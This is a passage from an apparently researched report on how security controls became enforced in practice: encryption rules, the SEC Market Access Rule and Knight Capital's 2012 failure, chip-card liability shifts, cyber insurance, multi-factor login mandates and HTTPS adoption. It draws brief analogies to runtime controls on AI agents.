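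HHS would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards", but the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) criticizes the proposal for not naming them. A program can check whether a disk uses a particular algorithm, but someone must first decide which algorithms meet the standard.

If HHS keeps to July 2027 and the 180-day period, encryption will become mandatory for patient data in early 2028 at the earliest, about 25 years after HHS first wrote the rule. It could easily take longer. The latest changes to the separate privacy rule, issued in November 2026, took 5 years and 11 months from proposal to final rule, according to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026). At that pace, the security rule would become final at the end of 2030.

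### Unfiltered orders and the Market Access Rule

In the United States, only brokers can be members of a stock exchange. Other traders' orders reach the exchange under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for them. These orders traditionally passed through the broker's systems, which could check them. But by the late 2000s, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders directly to the exchange without any checks, because checks slowed them down. People in the industry called this "unfiltered" or "naked" access.

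The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to end the practice in January 2010. Its proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), cited an estimate that unfiltered orders made up 38% of average daily volume in the US stock market. The SEC understood that some brokers relied on their customers' assurances that the customers had suitable controls. Those assurances were written rules, and a faulty trading program could break them quickly. The SEC gave the example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

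Real errors were already common. In 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The mistake cost the firm at least $225 million. In September 2008 erroneous orders from one firm briefly pushed Google's share price down by 93%. A year later Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but trading continued until the close.

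On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. That November, the SEC adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks on their own and their customers' orders before the orders reach an exchange, and the checks must be under the broker's own control. Some commenters had wanted exchanges to run the checks, which would have treated every order on a market alike. The SEC allowed brokers to use tools supplied by exchanges but kept the responsibility with the brokers.

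Most of the duties took effect on July 14, 2011. The SEC gave brokers until November 30 to install the checks on credit and capital limits, as the law firm Cadwalader told its clients.

### One order through the checks

The SEC specified what brokers must check but let them set the limits. In a hypothetical case, a broker limits a fund's total exposure to $1,000,000. The fund has already bought $300,000 of shares that day and has $450,000 of orders waiting at exchanges. Its trading program then submits an order to buy 10,000 shares at $20.10 each, or $201,000 in all, while the market price is $20.

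The broker's system confirms that the order comes from an authorised account, that the fund may trade this share and that the exchange has not halted trading in it. It then looks for obvious errors. The broker refuses prices more than 5% from the market price, so anything up to $21 is acceptable, and its size limit is 25,000 shares. The system also compares the order with recent ones to see whether the program is repeating itself. Finally, it adds up the fund's exposure:

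$300,000 bought + $450,000 waiting + $201,000 new = $951,000

This is below $1,000,000, so the order goes to the exchange. If the program sends the same order again a moment later, the total would be $1,152,000, so the system rejects the second order even if the duplicate check missed it. Mizuho's order would have failed earlier, at the price check.

The calculation includes orders that have not yet been executed. A check that counted only completed purchases would put exposure at $300,000 here and let several more orders pass before the first results came back. Several commenters objected because some strategies place many orders and expect only a few to go through. The SEC still insisted on counting orders as they are entered, but it let brokers discount them if a reasonable model showed that many would not be executed. If the broker assumed that half of the waiting orders would go through,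 the second order would bring exposure to only $726,000 and would pass. The protection then depends on whether the model is accurate on the day a program malfunctions.

A broker can also divide the limit among exchanges. With five exchanges, each gets $200,000, and the broker cannot move unused room from one to another. This is simpler to enforce but stricter. It would have blocked even the fund's first order, which was $1,000 over the limit for a single exchange.

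A $1,000,000 limit would stop new orders from the SEC's runaway program after 166 orders, or about a sixth of a second. No human supervisor could react that fast. This makes the rule a close precedent for runtime controls on AI agents, although many of an agent's actions lack the price and quantity that let software check a share order against a limit.

### Why Knight Capital's limits did not work

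Knight Capital was a large broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a year after the rule took effect, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure in detail. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of its findings.

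The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS divided the request into smaller orders, counted the shares it had bought and stopped at 1,000. Knight stopped using one function of SMARS in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the code that counted shares and did not test whether the unused function still worked without it.

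In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server on August 1, the old function started up and kept sending orders to the market because its stopping mechanism no longer worked. SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, leaving Knight with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion.

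Knight did have limits, as the table shows.

| Limit or check | Where it sat | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders | In the systems that passed orders to SMARS | The customers' orders were correct, and the error arose afterwards |
| A cap on prices more than 9.5% from the market price | On each customer order as it reached SMARS | It did not cover orders received before the market opened, such as these 212 |
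| Position limits for some trading groups | On the groups' positions | They left out orders still waiting to be executed |
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | On that account | It was not linked to any control that could block orders |
| PMON, the main tool for monitoring risk | After trades had taken place | Staff had to watch it, remember the limits and act, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy |

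Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a comparison would have exposed the problem almost at once. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access applies here, because Knight had put its best checks in front of SMARS, the component that failed. Those checks could not catch the orders SMARS sent out. The $2 million limit was set in a real system, but like a written policy, it did not block orders, and Knight's positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount.

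Knight's staff also failed to contain the error. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error in SMARS, but Knight had not set that system up to issue alerts, and nobody acted on the emails. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so the technology team tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too.

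Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule's requirements. But the reviewers mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks generated prices from test data by mistake, and it fixed that problem without looking for similar ones. The chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it did not certify compliance.

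The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in what it called its first enforcement action under the rule, more than two years after the duty took effect. The penalty was under 3% of what the accident had already cost. A broker deciding whether to pay for better controls therefore stood to lose far more from an accident than from a fine.

### The European kill switch

The European Union's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, which have applied since January 2018, went further. Such a firm must have a kill function that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. It must also check the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, and limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. Once the algorithm reaches this limit, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on.

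A kill function would have helped Knight, whose staff failed to stop the orders for 45 minutes. But it cannot undo completed trades, and Knight was making about 1,500 a second. It also relies on a person to recognise the emergency and accept the consequences of stopping. The automatic limit on repetition doesn't need anyone to make that decision, and it fits the Knight failure much better.

### Did the failures cause the rules?

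The table dates the cases by the five stages. The European rules are not included.

| Stage | Encryption of federal laptops | Encryption of patient data | Checks on US share orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | February 2005 at the latest | 2003 | Before 2010, in exchange rules and guidance |
| Enforceable | 2000 at the latest | 2000 at the latest | Before 2010, at many brokers |
| Required | May 2007, without fines | Proposed in January 2025 | July and November 2011 |
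| Default | 2013 to 2024, on Windows | 2013 to 2024, on Windows | Before 2010 for much ordinary trading |
| Refused | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Share orders have not reached the refused stage. An exchange doesn't refuse an order merely because the broker failed to check it, and the exchanges accepted Knight's orders.

The flash crash probably didn't prompt the Market Access Rule. The SEC proposed the rule more than three months before the crash, and the comment period had closed by then. It adopted the rule "substantially as proposed", and the main changes answered points that commenters had raised. The crash was also not a clear example of the problem. A joint investigation by the SEC and the futures regulator traced it largely to an automated program that sold a very large number of futures contracts for an investment fund, whereas the new rule covered securities. The smaller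 errors at Google, Southwest and elsewhere are more likely to have prompted the rule. The crash may have hurried the SEC along, but the rule would probably have passed anyway, because nearly all of the 47 comment letters had supported its aim.

There is stronger evidence that the VA theft prompted government action. OMB issued its memo only a month after the theft was announced, and the memo addressed details of the case, including the handling of database extracts. The theft gave OMB a reason to press agencies to apply controls that NIST had already written down, but it did not produce a new security rule. Other agencies were losing data at the same time, so a similar memo might have followed within a year or so even without the theft.

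In both cases officials had a text ready when the failure made news, but that is not always enough to create a legal duty. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, and stole data on about 190 million people in the largest known breach of US health records. HHS published its draft rule less than a year later and still has not made it final. OMB could simply instruct agencies, and the SEC thought that many brokers' existing controls already met most of its requirements. HHS, however, needs thousands of hospitals and clinics to pay for changes they have not yet made, and it issued its proposal weeks before a new administration that wanted fewer regulations took office.

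## Liability and insurance: payment cards and multi-factor login

Card networks and insurers, like regulators, can make a missing control expensive. They can do it by contract, because they decide who pays when something goes wrong. If the loss falls on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, that party has a reason to buy the control even if nobody orders it to. Chip cards in the United States are close to a textbook case of this. Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code or hardware key, is much harder to interpret because insurers, regulators and software companies all began insisting on it within a few years of each other.

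### The card industry's written rule

In December 2004 the large card networks combined their security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It sets rules for how shops and payment companies handle card numbers, such as encrypting them on public networks. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, call it remarkably prescriptive compared with most public regulation. Companies must validate compliance every year, and the networks can fine those that lose data while breaking the rules. In the worst case, the networks can stop a company from accepting cards.

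That threat is severe, but complying does not reliably protect a company from it. Woods and Moore note that after nearly every high-profile theft of card data, investigators found that the company had not been compliant. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, lost more than 100 million card numbers in 2008. Assessors had certified it that spring, and Visa removed it from its list of compliant companies once the breach became public. Woods and Moore think such findings weakened the incentive to spend money on compliance. An annual assessment also cannot show that a company still follows a long list of rules six months later.

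PCI DSS also left most fraud losses with the parties that already bore them. A thief who steals card numbers from a restaurant uses them at other shops, so the restaurant loses nothing unless investigators trace the theft back to it.

### One counterfeit card

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to compute a new code for each purchase, which the bank checks. Copying one code does not help the thief with the next purchase.

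France had chip cards in 1986, according to Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10* (EMV is the technical standard for chip cards). American banks and shops had little reason to move first, because chip cards and chip readers are useful only together. In August 2011 Visa announced that it would change who pays for counterfeit card fraud, and the other large networks followed. The change took effect in shops in October 2015.

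Visa (2017) set out the allocation of liability in a leaflet for petrol stations. The same rule applied to these stations, but from a later date. "Bank" here means the bank that issued the card.

| Card that the thief copied | Merchant's terminal | Who paid before the shift | Who pays after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Bank | Bank |
| Stripe only | Chip | Bank | Bank |
| Chip | Chip | Bank | Bank |
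| Chip | Stripe only | Bank | Merchant |

Suppose a thief copies the stripe of a customer's chip card onto a blank card and uses it to buy a $600 television. The shop has an old terminal, so the cashier swipes the card, and the bank approves the sale. The customer later disputes the charge and the bank refunds her. Before October 2015 the bank would have lost the $600, but now it takes the money back from the shop through a *chargeback*.

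A chip terminal would probably have stopped the sale. The stripe of a chip card includes a code showing that the card has a chip, so the terminal would have asked the customer to insert the card. The thief's blank card has no working chip. If the fraud had succeeded anyway, the bank would have paid.

Only the last row of the table changed, but it gave both shops and banks a reason to act. A shop could avoid the loss by installing a chip terminal, and a bank could pass the loss on only if it had put a chip on the card. The incentive was stronger for some shops than for others. If a new terminal costs $500, an electronics shop recovers the money by preventing the theft of one television, but a hairdresser may never see a counterfeit card because a haircut can't be resold.

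The liability shift was also much easier to predict than a PCI DSS penalty. A shop knew that it would not pay for counterfeit-card fraud if it installed the terminal, and that otherwise it would receive a separate chargeback for the amount of each loss.

### What the chip changed

Chips took several years to become the normal way to pay in person.

| Date | US in-person card transactions that used the chip |
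|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 2.0% |
| End of 2016 | 18.6% |
| 2018 | 53.5% |
| 2019 | 63% |
| 2024 | 93.5% |

The first two figures come from Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*, the next two from a later Digital Transactions report, and the last from that publication's ten-year review. About four years passed between the announcement and the liability shift, and it took another two or three years for chips to handle half of all transactions. Shops often had to wait for their equipment to be certified, which in 2015 took four to six months for systems that combined hardware, software and payment processing from different companies.

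Visa (2019) reported that counterfeit losses fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at shops that had upgraded to chip terminals, and by 62% across all merchants, upgraded or not. Visa had pushed for the change and was reporting on its own success, but one would expect a large fall from the way a chip works.

The Federal Reserve's figures show less improvement, because they include fraud that chips cannot stop. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) compares the first full year after the shift with the year before. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, but remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total fraud rose by $0.4 billion. Card spending also grew, and the overall fraud rate barely changed, at about $13.50 per $10,000 spent.

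Remote fraud surged in other countries after they introduced chip cards. In the United States, Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, found no immediate surge in the rate for debit cards, only a gradual rise over the decade. People were also buying more online, which would have increased the dollar total of remote fraud even if thieves had not moved online.

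Debit payments in the United States run over two kinds of network: those of the large card brands, where customers traditionally signed, and those that grew out of cash machines, where they entered a PIN. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, also reports in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (2025) that the rate of counterfeit fraud for in-person purchases with ordinary debit cards did not decline on the card brands' networks. Fraud with lost and stolen cards increased, and a chip does not prevent such fraud if nobody asks for a PIN. Banks' loss rates on these in-person payments fell, while those of merchants and cardholders rose.

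This does not necessarily contradict Visa's figures, which are dollar amounts rather than rates, include credit cards and end in early 2019. But it does show that shifting a loss to someone else may not reduce it. Merchants' share of debit card fraud losses rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs*, probably in part because online shopping grew. Total debit fraud losses at large banks also kept rising, reaching $17.63 per $10,000 in 2023, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported.

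Digital Transactions cites an estimate that banks, merchants and cash machine operators spent $10.5 billion preparing for the shift in 2015, with merchants paying most of it. That is nearly three times the total in-person card fraud that year. The card networks only had to change their contracts, whereas a regulator would have had to defend such a figure in public, as HHS has had to do with its encryption proposal.

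### Petrol pumps and online shops

Petrol stations are a useful comparison because they got a temporary exemption. Replacing a card reader inside a pump is a bigger job than replacing one on a shop counter, because the station may also need new pump controls and a new system indoors. The networks therefore first gave pumps until October 2017. Visa then moved the date to October 2020 because equipment was not ready (Visa, *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed*), and later to April 17, 2021 because of the pandemic.

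While the exemption lasted, banks paid for most of the fraud from *skimmers*, devices that thieves hide in pumps to copy magnetic stripes (Krebs on Security, 2016), so stations had little reason to hurry. An August 2019 survey described by Blubrry found that 70% of fuel sellers had not yet upgraded, although about 80% of American storefronts accepted chips by then. The liability rule probably explains much of this difference, but pumps were also harder to convert. Visa could also tolerate the delay. According to NAFCU, it estimated that fraud at pumps made up about 1.3% of US payment fraud, and it added a monitoring programme for stations with unusually high losses.

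Visa (2021) was still telling the fuel industry that the date was "not a deadline" and that each merchant could decide whether to upgrade. Of the five stages, chips have reached the required stage through a financial penalty, but not the refused stage, because many terminals still accept a magnetic stripe.

This method works less well for online shops, which usually bear the loss when a thief uses a stolen card number but cannot read a chip through a customer's browser. They can compare addresses or turn away suspicious orders, but they risk losing honest customers. The bank can more easily check who is paying, for example by sending the customer a code. European Union rules that applied from September 2019 made banks use multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, for many online payments.

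### Multi-factor login from 2005 to 2021

In the 1980s, companies could already buy small devices that displayed one-time codes for multi-factor login. PCI DSS required two factors for remote access to card systems from its first version.

In October 2005 American bank regulators declared that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk online banking, and they expected banks to respond by the end of 2006. But they also accepted "layered security" or other suitable controls, so banks could avoid adding a second factor, just as hospitals could avoid encrypting data under the encryption rule. Many banks asked for the customer's first school or mother's maiden name instead. The answer to such a question works like a second password, and a thief can often look it up. In 2011 the regulators told banks not to rely on basic challenge questions as their main control.

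New York's financial regulator was stricter. Its cybersecurity rule took effect in March 2017, and from March 2018 banks, insurers and other licensed firms had to use multi-factor login for anyone reaching their internal networks from outside. A firm's security chief could approve an equivalent control in writing. In April 2021 the regulator fined National Securities Corporation $3 million after intruders broke into employees' accounts, partly for not fully introducing multi-factor login and for certifying that it complied with the rule. The regulator later widened the multi-factor requirement, which since November 2025 has covered almost anyone using any of a firm's systems.

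In its 2006 memo after the theft of the veterans' data, the White House had already recommended that federal agencies require a second proof of identity for remote logins. Fifteen years later, many agencies still lacked it on some systems. In May 2021, after Russian intelligence had broken into several departments through software from SolarWinds, President Biden ordered civilian agencies to adopt multi-factor login within 180 days or explain in writing why they couldn't. In January 2022 the White House asked for methods that resist *phishing*, because a fake website can collect a user's one-time code and pass it to the real site within seconds.

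### Insurers before ransomware

Some researchers expected insurers to get companies to adopt good security controls, which regulators had not done. An insurer pays when a customer suffers a breach, so it has reason to want good controls and to charge less to customers who have them. Insurers did something like this in the market's first years. Woods and Wolff report in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* that around 2000 AIG offered 25% off to customers with a certified security audit, and that one insurer thought the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on reducing clients' risks.

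Then cyber insurance became profitable and more insurers entered the market. Insurers replaced audits with questionnaires, and customers chose whoever asked the fewest questions. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, reviewed earlier studies, and found that insurance had little influence on security by 2019. One of those studies found that 45% of the pricing formulas insurers had filed with American regulators had no security component. Insurers offered only small discounts for security controls. Woods and Moore point out that most controls cost far more than they save in premiums, so a discount mostly rewards customers who already have the control.

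Insurers also rarely punished customers who neglected security. One exception was an insurer that refused to pay Cottage Health, a hospital group, because Cottage had left systems unpatched and on factory settings after saying otherwise in its application. Many people in the industry thought Cottage's advisers should have negotiated a contract without the terms that allowed this. Brokers had an incentive to remove such terms because they usually earn a percentage of the premium, and broad cover costs more than a policy with conditions.

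Card networks avoided this competition by writing one standard together and all enforcing it. Woods and Moore think insurers who tried the same would probably break competition law. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, Talesh (2025) calls insurers "symbolic regulators", which fits this period well. Insurers did help customers after an attack by paying for lawyers and investigators at prices negotiated in advance.

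### Ransomware and the hard market

*Ransomware* locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals had used it for years before it troubled insurers much. Kenneally (2022) reports that the average payment by American businesses rose from under $10,000 in late 2018 to more than $178,000 by mid-2020. Attackers also hit small companies that had no valuable data to steal but could not work without their computers.

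The damage appears in insurers' *loss ratios*, the share of premiums spent on claims. In Woods and Wolff's table of the largest American cyber insurers, AIG's ratio was 36% in 2018, 101% in 2020 and 131% in 2021, so in 2020 and 2021 it lost money on the product even before paying its other costs. The typical large insurer's ratio rose from about a quarter to about three quarters.

Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that for two decades applicants and brokers sought out the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices, so an insurer that understood security would have lost customers by acting on its knowledge. Once ransomware made careless underwriting expensive, careless insurers could no longer undercut the others, and those that understood security could ask more of applicants. Insurers raised prices, and some cut their maximum payout from $5 million to between $1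 million and $3 million, as Security Magazine reported in 2021. The industry calls a period of high prices and strict conditions a *hard market*.

*Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and a workshop with 96 professionals who had experience of the British insurance market. The controls that insurers demanded most often included multi-factor login (for all accounts or at least for remote access), offline backups and regular patching. One participant could recite the list from memory. Another said that customers would not act on security until reimbursement depended on it.

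This is good evidence that insurers changed their demands and that applicants felt the pressure, but weaker evidence about what applicants installed. Mott and colleagues describe a client with monitoring software that nobody had ever switched from learning to blocking. The client could truthfully tick the box, because the form asked only whether it had the software. Another client told its insurer that it made backups, but the last one was eighteen months old. Insurers could scan a customer's systems from the internet, but these scans miss most of what happens inside. A proper assessment cost at least £15,000, not much less than many organisations paid for the policy. Insurers will have the same trouble if they use a form to find out what an AI agent is allowed to do.

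Some insurers did begin to check application answers after an attack. In July 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said on its application that it used multi-factor login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers had found that the company used it only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. Unlike the Cottage Health dispute, this case concerned a control that insurers across the market were by then demanding.

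A few organisations could not get insurance whatever they did, so insurers had no influence on them. One broker told Mott and colleagues that it no longer wrote policies for the public sector, including county councils and police authorities, "even with good security".

### Vendors make it compulsory

Software companies, unlike insurers, could refuse logins that lacked a second factor. For years they had offered multi-factor login as an option, with poor results. Google introduced it for ordinary accounts in 2011, and in January 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active users had turned it on. The large vendors then stopped leaving the choice to users.

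| Company | Who was affected | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | New business customers of its cloud login service, by default | October 2019 |
| Google | 150 million accounts, switched on automatically, and 2 million YouTube creators, who had to use it | Late 2021 |
| GitHub | People who contribute code | March 2023 |
| Amazon Web Services | The *root* users who control an entire account, starting with large organisations | May 2024 |
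| Microsoft | Anyone signing in to the administration site of its Azure cloud | October 2024 |
| Google Cloud | Users who sign in with a password | 2025 |

GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, published the clearest figures on adoption. When it announced its plan in May 2022, only 16.5% of its active users had a second factor. Attackers had been taking over developers' accounts and adding malicious code to packages that thousands of other programs used. GitHub divided contributors into groups and gave each person 45 days to enrol, plus a week's grace, then blocked normal use until they enrolled. It later reported that 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled. Adoption among all active contributors rose by only 54%, because the requirement did not reach everyone in the first year.

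GitHub's figures cover enrolment but not stolen accounts. Google reported that compromises fell by half among the people it had enrolled automatically. In a 2023 Microsoft study of business accounts, the risk of compromise was over 99% lower with multi-factor login. Both figures show a reduction, but neither would apply everywhere, because the two companies had different users and existing protections, and people who choose a second factor may be more careful in other ways.

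### How much did insurers cause?

Surveys suggest that insurers have a large influence on companies' security spending. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites one survey in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and another in which 76% had invested more in order to apply. Delinea and Sophos, the companies behind the surveys, sell security products, and the report comes from an association of insurers. A company that buys software before applying for insurance might also have bought it anyway.

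A study by Dingchen Ning, which Pain and Romanosky also describe, used records from a large American broker. Firms' own answers about their security helped to predict whether they obtained cover in 2021 and 2022. Security ratings from outside companies barely affected premiums, although such ratings predict incidents with some success. So insurers seem to have used security as an entry requirement rather than a reason for a discount. This fits what Mott and colleagues heard, and it may be why the hard market had an effect when earlier discounts had not, since a company that needs insurance to win a contract can easily ignore a saving of a few hundred dollars but cannot ignore a refusal.

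Insurance may not be the only reason multi-factor login spread. Microsoft reported that 11% of its business cloud accounts used multi-factor login in January 2020, and that 22% of its customers' accounts had strong authentication at the end of 2021. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but nearly four fifths of accounts still lacked strong authentication after the worst two years of ransomware losses. The increase also coincided with the pandemic, when far more employees began logging in from home, and with the ransomware attacks, which frightened companies with and without insurance. In 2022 only 43% of British businesses had any cyber insurance, and people with personal accounts at Google or GitHub did not have to answer an insurer's questionnaire.

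If one counts accounts, there is therefore a strong case that vendors did the most to spread multi-factor login. GitHub's requirement brought in nearly everyone it covered, whereas years of encouragement had persuaded about one user in six. The case is weaker for the remote access systems of medium-sized companies in 2020 to 2022, which criminals often used to get in. Most vendors had not yet made a second factor compulsory on those systems, and insurers were asking about them. Insurers may well have done more than anyone else for this group, but proving it would require comparing similar insured and uninsured companies that used the same software.

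Events after 2022 provide a partial test. Loss ratios improved, and Woodruff Sawyer's *Looking Ahead* described a market returning to normal as 2023 approached, after price increases and a drop in ransomware attacks. Woods and Wolff could not tell whether the improvement came from better security or from the war in Ukraine disrupting ransomware gangs. Premiums then fell from 2023 as insurers began competing again. If Woods and Moore are right about competition, requirements should have loosened too.

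There is little good evidence on whether insurers relaxed the requirement for multi-factor login when the market softened. Pain and Romanosky report that the insurer Allianz turned away an airport partly because it lacked multi-factor login for remote access, so at least one large insurer still treated it as a condition. They also say that insurance terms do not always give firms with weak security a strong incentive to improve. Insurers may have kept asking about multi-factor login but scrutinized the answers less. But a company that has given every employee a second factor has little to gain from removing it when its insurer relaxes, and since 2024 its cloud provider might not let administrators log in without one.

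## Browsers, mail providers and cloud companies as enforcers

Cloud companies could make multi-factor login compulsory because customers must log in through a page the companies control. Browser makers and mail providers control similar points. Roughly two thirds of the world's web browsing is done in Google's Chrome, so if Chrome refuses to open a website, the site loses most of its visitors until its owner fixes the problem. Google can enforce a rule this way without inspecting the owner, imposing a fine or even knowing who the owner is.

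But a gatekeeper also risks losing users when it refuses something. People who get an error page from a site that worked yesterday are likely to blame the browser, and they can open the site in another one. This risk is small once nearly every site complies, so gatekeepers tend to enforce a rule late, after something else has made compliance easy.

### Encrypted websites before 2015

If a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone on the path, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot, can read or change the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and uses a *certificate* to confirm that the browser has reached the site named in the address bar. Netscape's browser supported HTTPS by 1995. For the next fifteen years, security specialists advised sites to use it for logins and payments, and from 2004 the payment card standard required encryption for card numbers. Many sites encrypted only the login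 page, because certificates cost money, encryption used computing power, and somebody had to install and renew each certificate.

Encrypting only the login page leaves accounts exposed. After a login, the site gives the browser a *cookie*, which the browser sends with every later request in place of the password. On an unencrypted connection, an eavesdropper can copy the cookie and take over the account. Specialists had known this for years when Eric Butler, a software developer, released a free Firefox add-on called Firesheep in October 2010. It listed the Facebook and Twitter accounts of people on the same open Wi-Fi network, and a double click opened any of them. Facebook offered full encryption as an option three months later but did not make it the default for everyone until 2013. Gmail had already made it the default in January 2010.

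In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that showed how much internet traffic American and British agencies were intercepting. Yahoo encrypted its mail service by default the following January. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, write that publicity about surveillance and tampering led to the industry's joint efforts to promote HTTPS. On a Japanese network link they examined, HTTPS grew from about 20% of web traffic in January 2014 to about 40% three years later.

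Firesheep and the Snowden disclosures mainly pushed large companies to encrypt their traffic, which had engineers to do the work and reputations to protect. Both had much less effect on the rest of the web. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2015, five years after Firesheep, only 30–45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS.

### Free certificates from Let's Encrypt

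The owner of a small site paid for the certificate, while visitors got most of the protection. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, Aertsen (2016) attributes the delay in HTTPS adoption to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate issuer that opened to the public in December 2015, addressed both problems by giving certificates away and automating the technical work.

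A program on the web server requests a certificate from Let's Encrypt for a site such as example.org. Let's Encrypt sends back a random value for the program to publish at a particular address on that site, then checks that address. If the value is there, whoever made the request must control the site, so Let's Encrypt issues a certificate that lasts 90 days. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

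*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) explains that automation also reduces configuration errors, and that large hosting companies built the process into their services. Many site owners therefore got HTTPS without having to decide anything. According to the paper's abstract, by January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates in use than all other trusted issuers combined.

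### How much each trigger explains

| Date | Page loads over HTTPS | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45%, depending on the device | Chrome |
| Late 2015 | 39% | Firefox |
| January 2017 | 50% | Firefox |
| End of 2017 | 67% | Firefox |
| End of 2018 | 77% | Firefox |
| Late 2019 | Over 80% | Firefox |
| Around 2020 | 95–99% | Chrome |
| October 2025 | 97% to over 99%, public sites only | Chrome |

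The Chrome figures come from Thompson and colleagues. The Firefox figures for 2015 and 2019 come from ISRG (2019), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt. The January 2017 figure comes from Threatpost's *HTTPS Hits 50 Percent Traffic Milestone* (2017), and the other two Firefox figures come from Let's Encrypt's year-end reviews.

Part of the jump between 2019 and 2020 probably comes from a change in the metric. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads are encrypted. The other returns to Google after each result, which raises the share to 50%. In February 2017, the encrypted share for Chrome on Windows in the United States was 63% or 77%, depending on whether moves within a page were counted.

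Let's Encrypt is probably the main reason HTTPS grew among small sites. Felt and colleagues scanned about a million sites and found that the share offering HTTPS rose from 30% to 40% between April 2016 and February 2017. They credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. Among 100 popular sites outside Google, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in a year, which they attribute to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. The researchers worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, some of which were promoting HTTPS, and they did not test their explanations against others. But the timing and the kind of site that changed are consistent with their explanations.

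The effect of Chrome's "Not secure" label, which Google extended to every HTTP page in July 2018, is harder to see. The encrypted share of Firefox page loads rose by 17 points in 2017 and by only 10 in 2018. There was less left to convert by then, but the fraction of remaining unencrypted page loads that disappeared each year also fell slightly, from about 34% in 2017 to 30% in 2018. However, Google had announced the plan in September 2016 and had labelled HTTP pages with password fields since January 2017, so some site owners may have switched early to avoid the label.

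A legal duty probably helped spread HTTPS on US federal websites. In June 2015 the White House told federal agencies to use HTTPS on all public websites by the end of 2016. 18F's *Tracking the US governments progress on moving HTTPS* (2017) found that HTTPS support among executive branch domains went from a clear minority to a clear majority, overtaking the private sector. 18F was itself a government technology office, but private sites could get the same free certificates over the same months, so the certificates alone probably don't explain the federal lead.

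### From a label to a permission prompt

The HTTPS share almost stopped rising after 2020. In October 2026 Chrome began asking users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes Chrome's earlier warning label as the strongest warning possible while much of the web still used HTTP. But the label appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection, and it never appeared when an HTTP address immediately redirected to an encrypted page.

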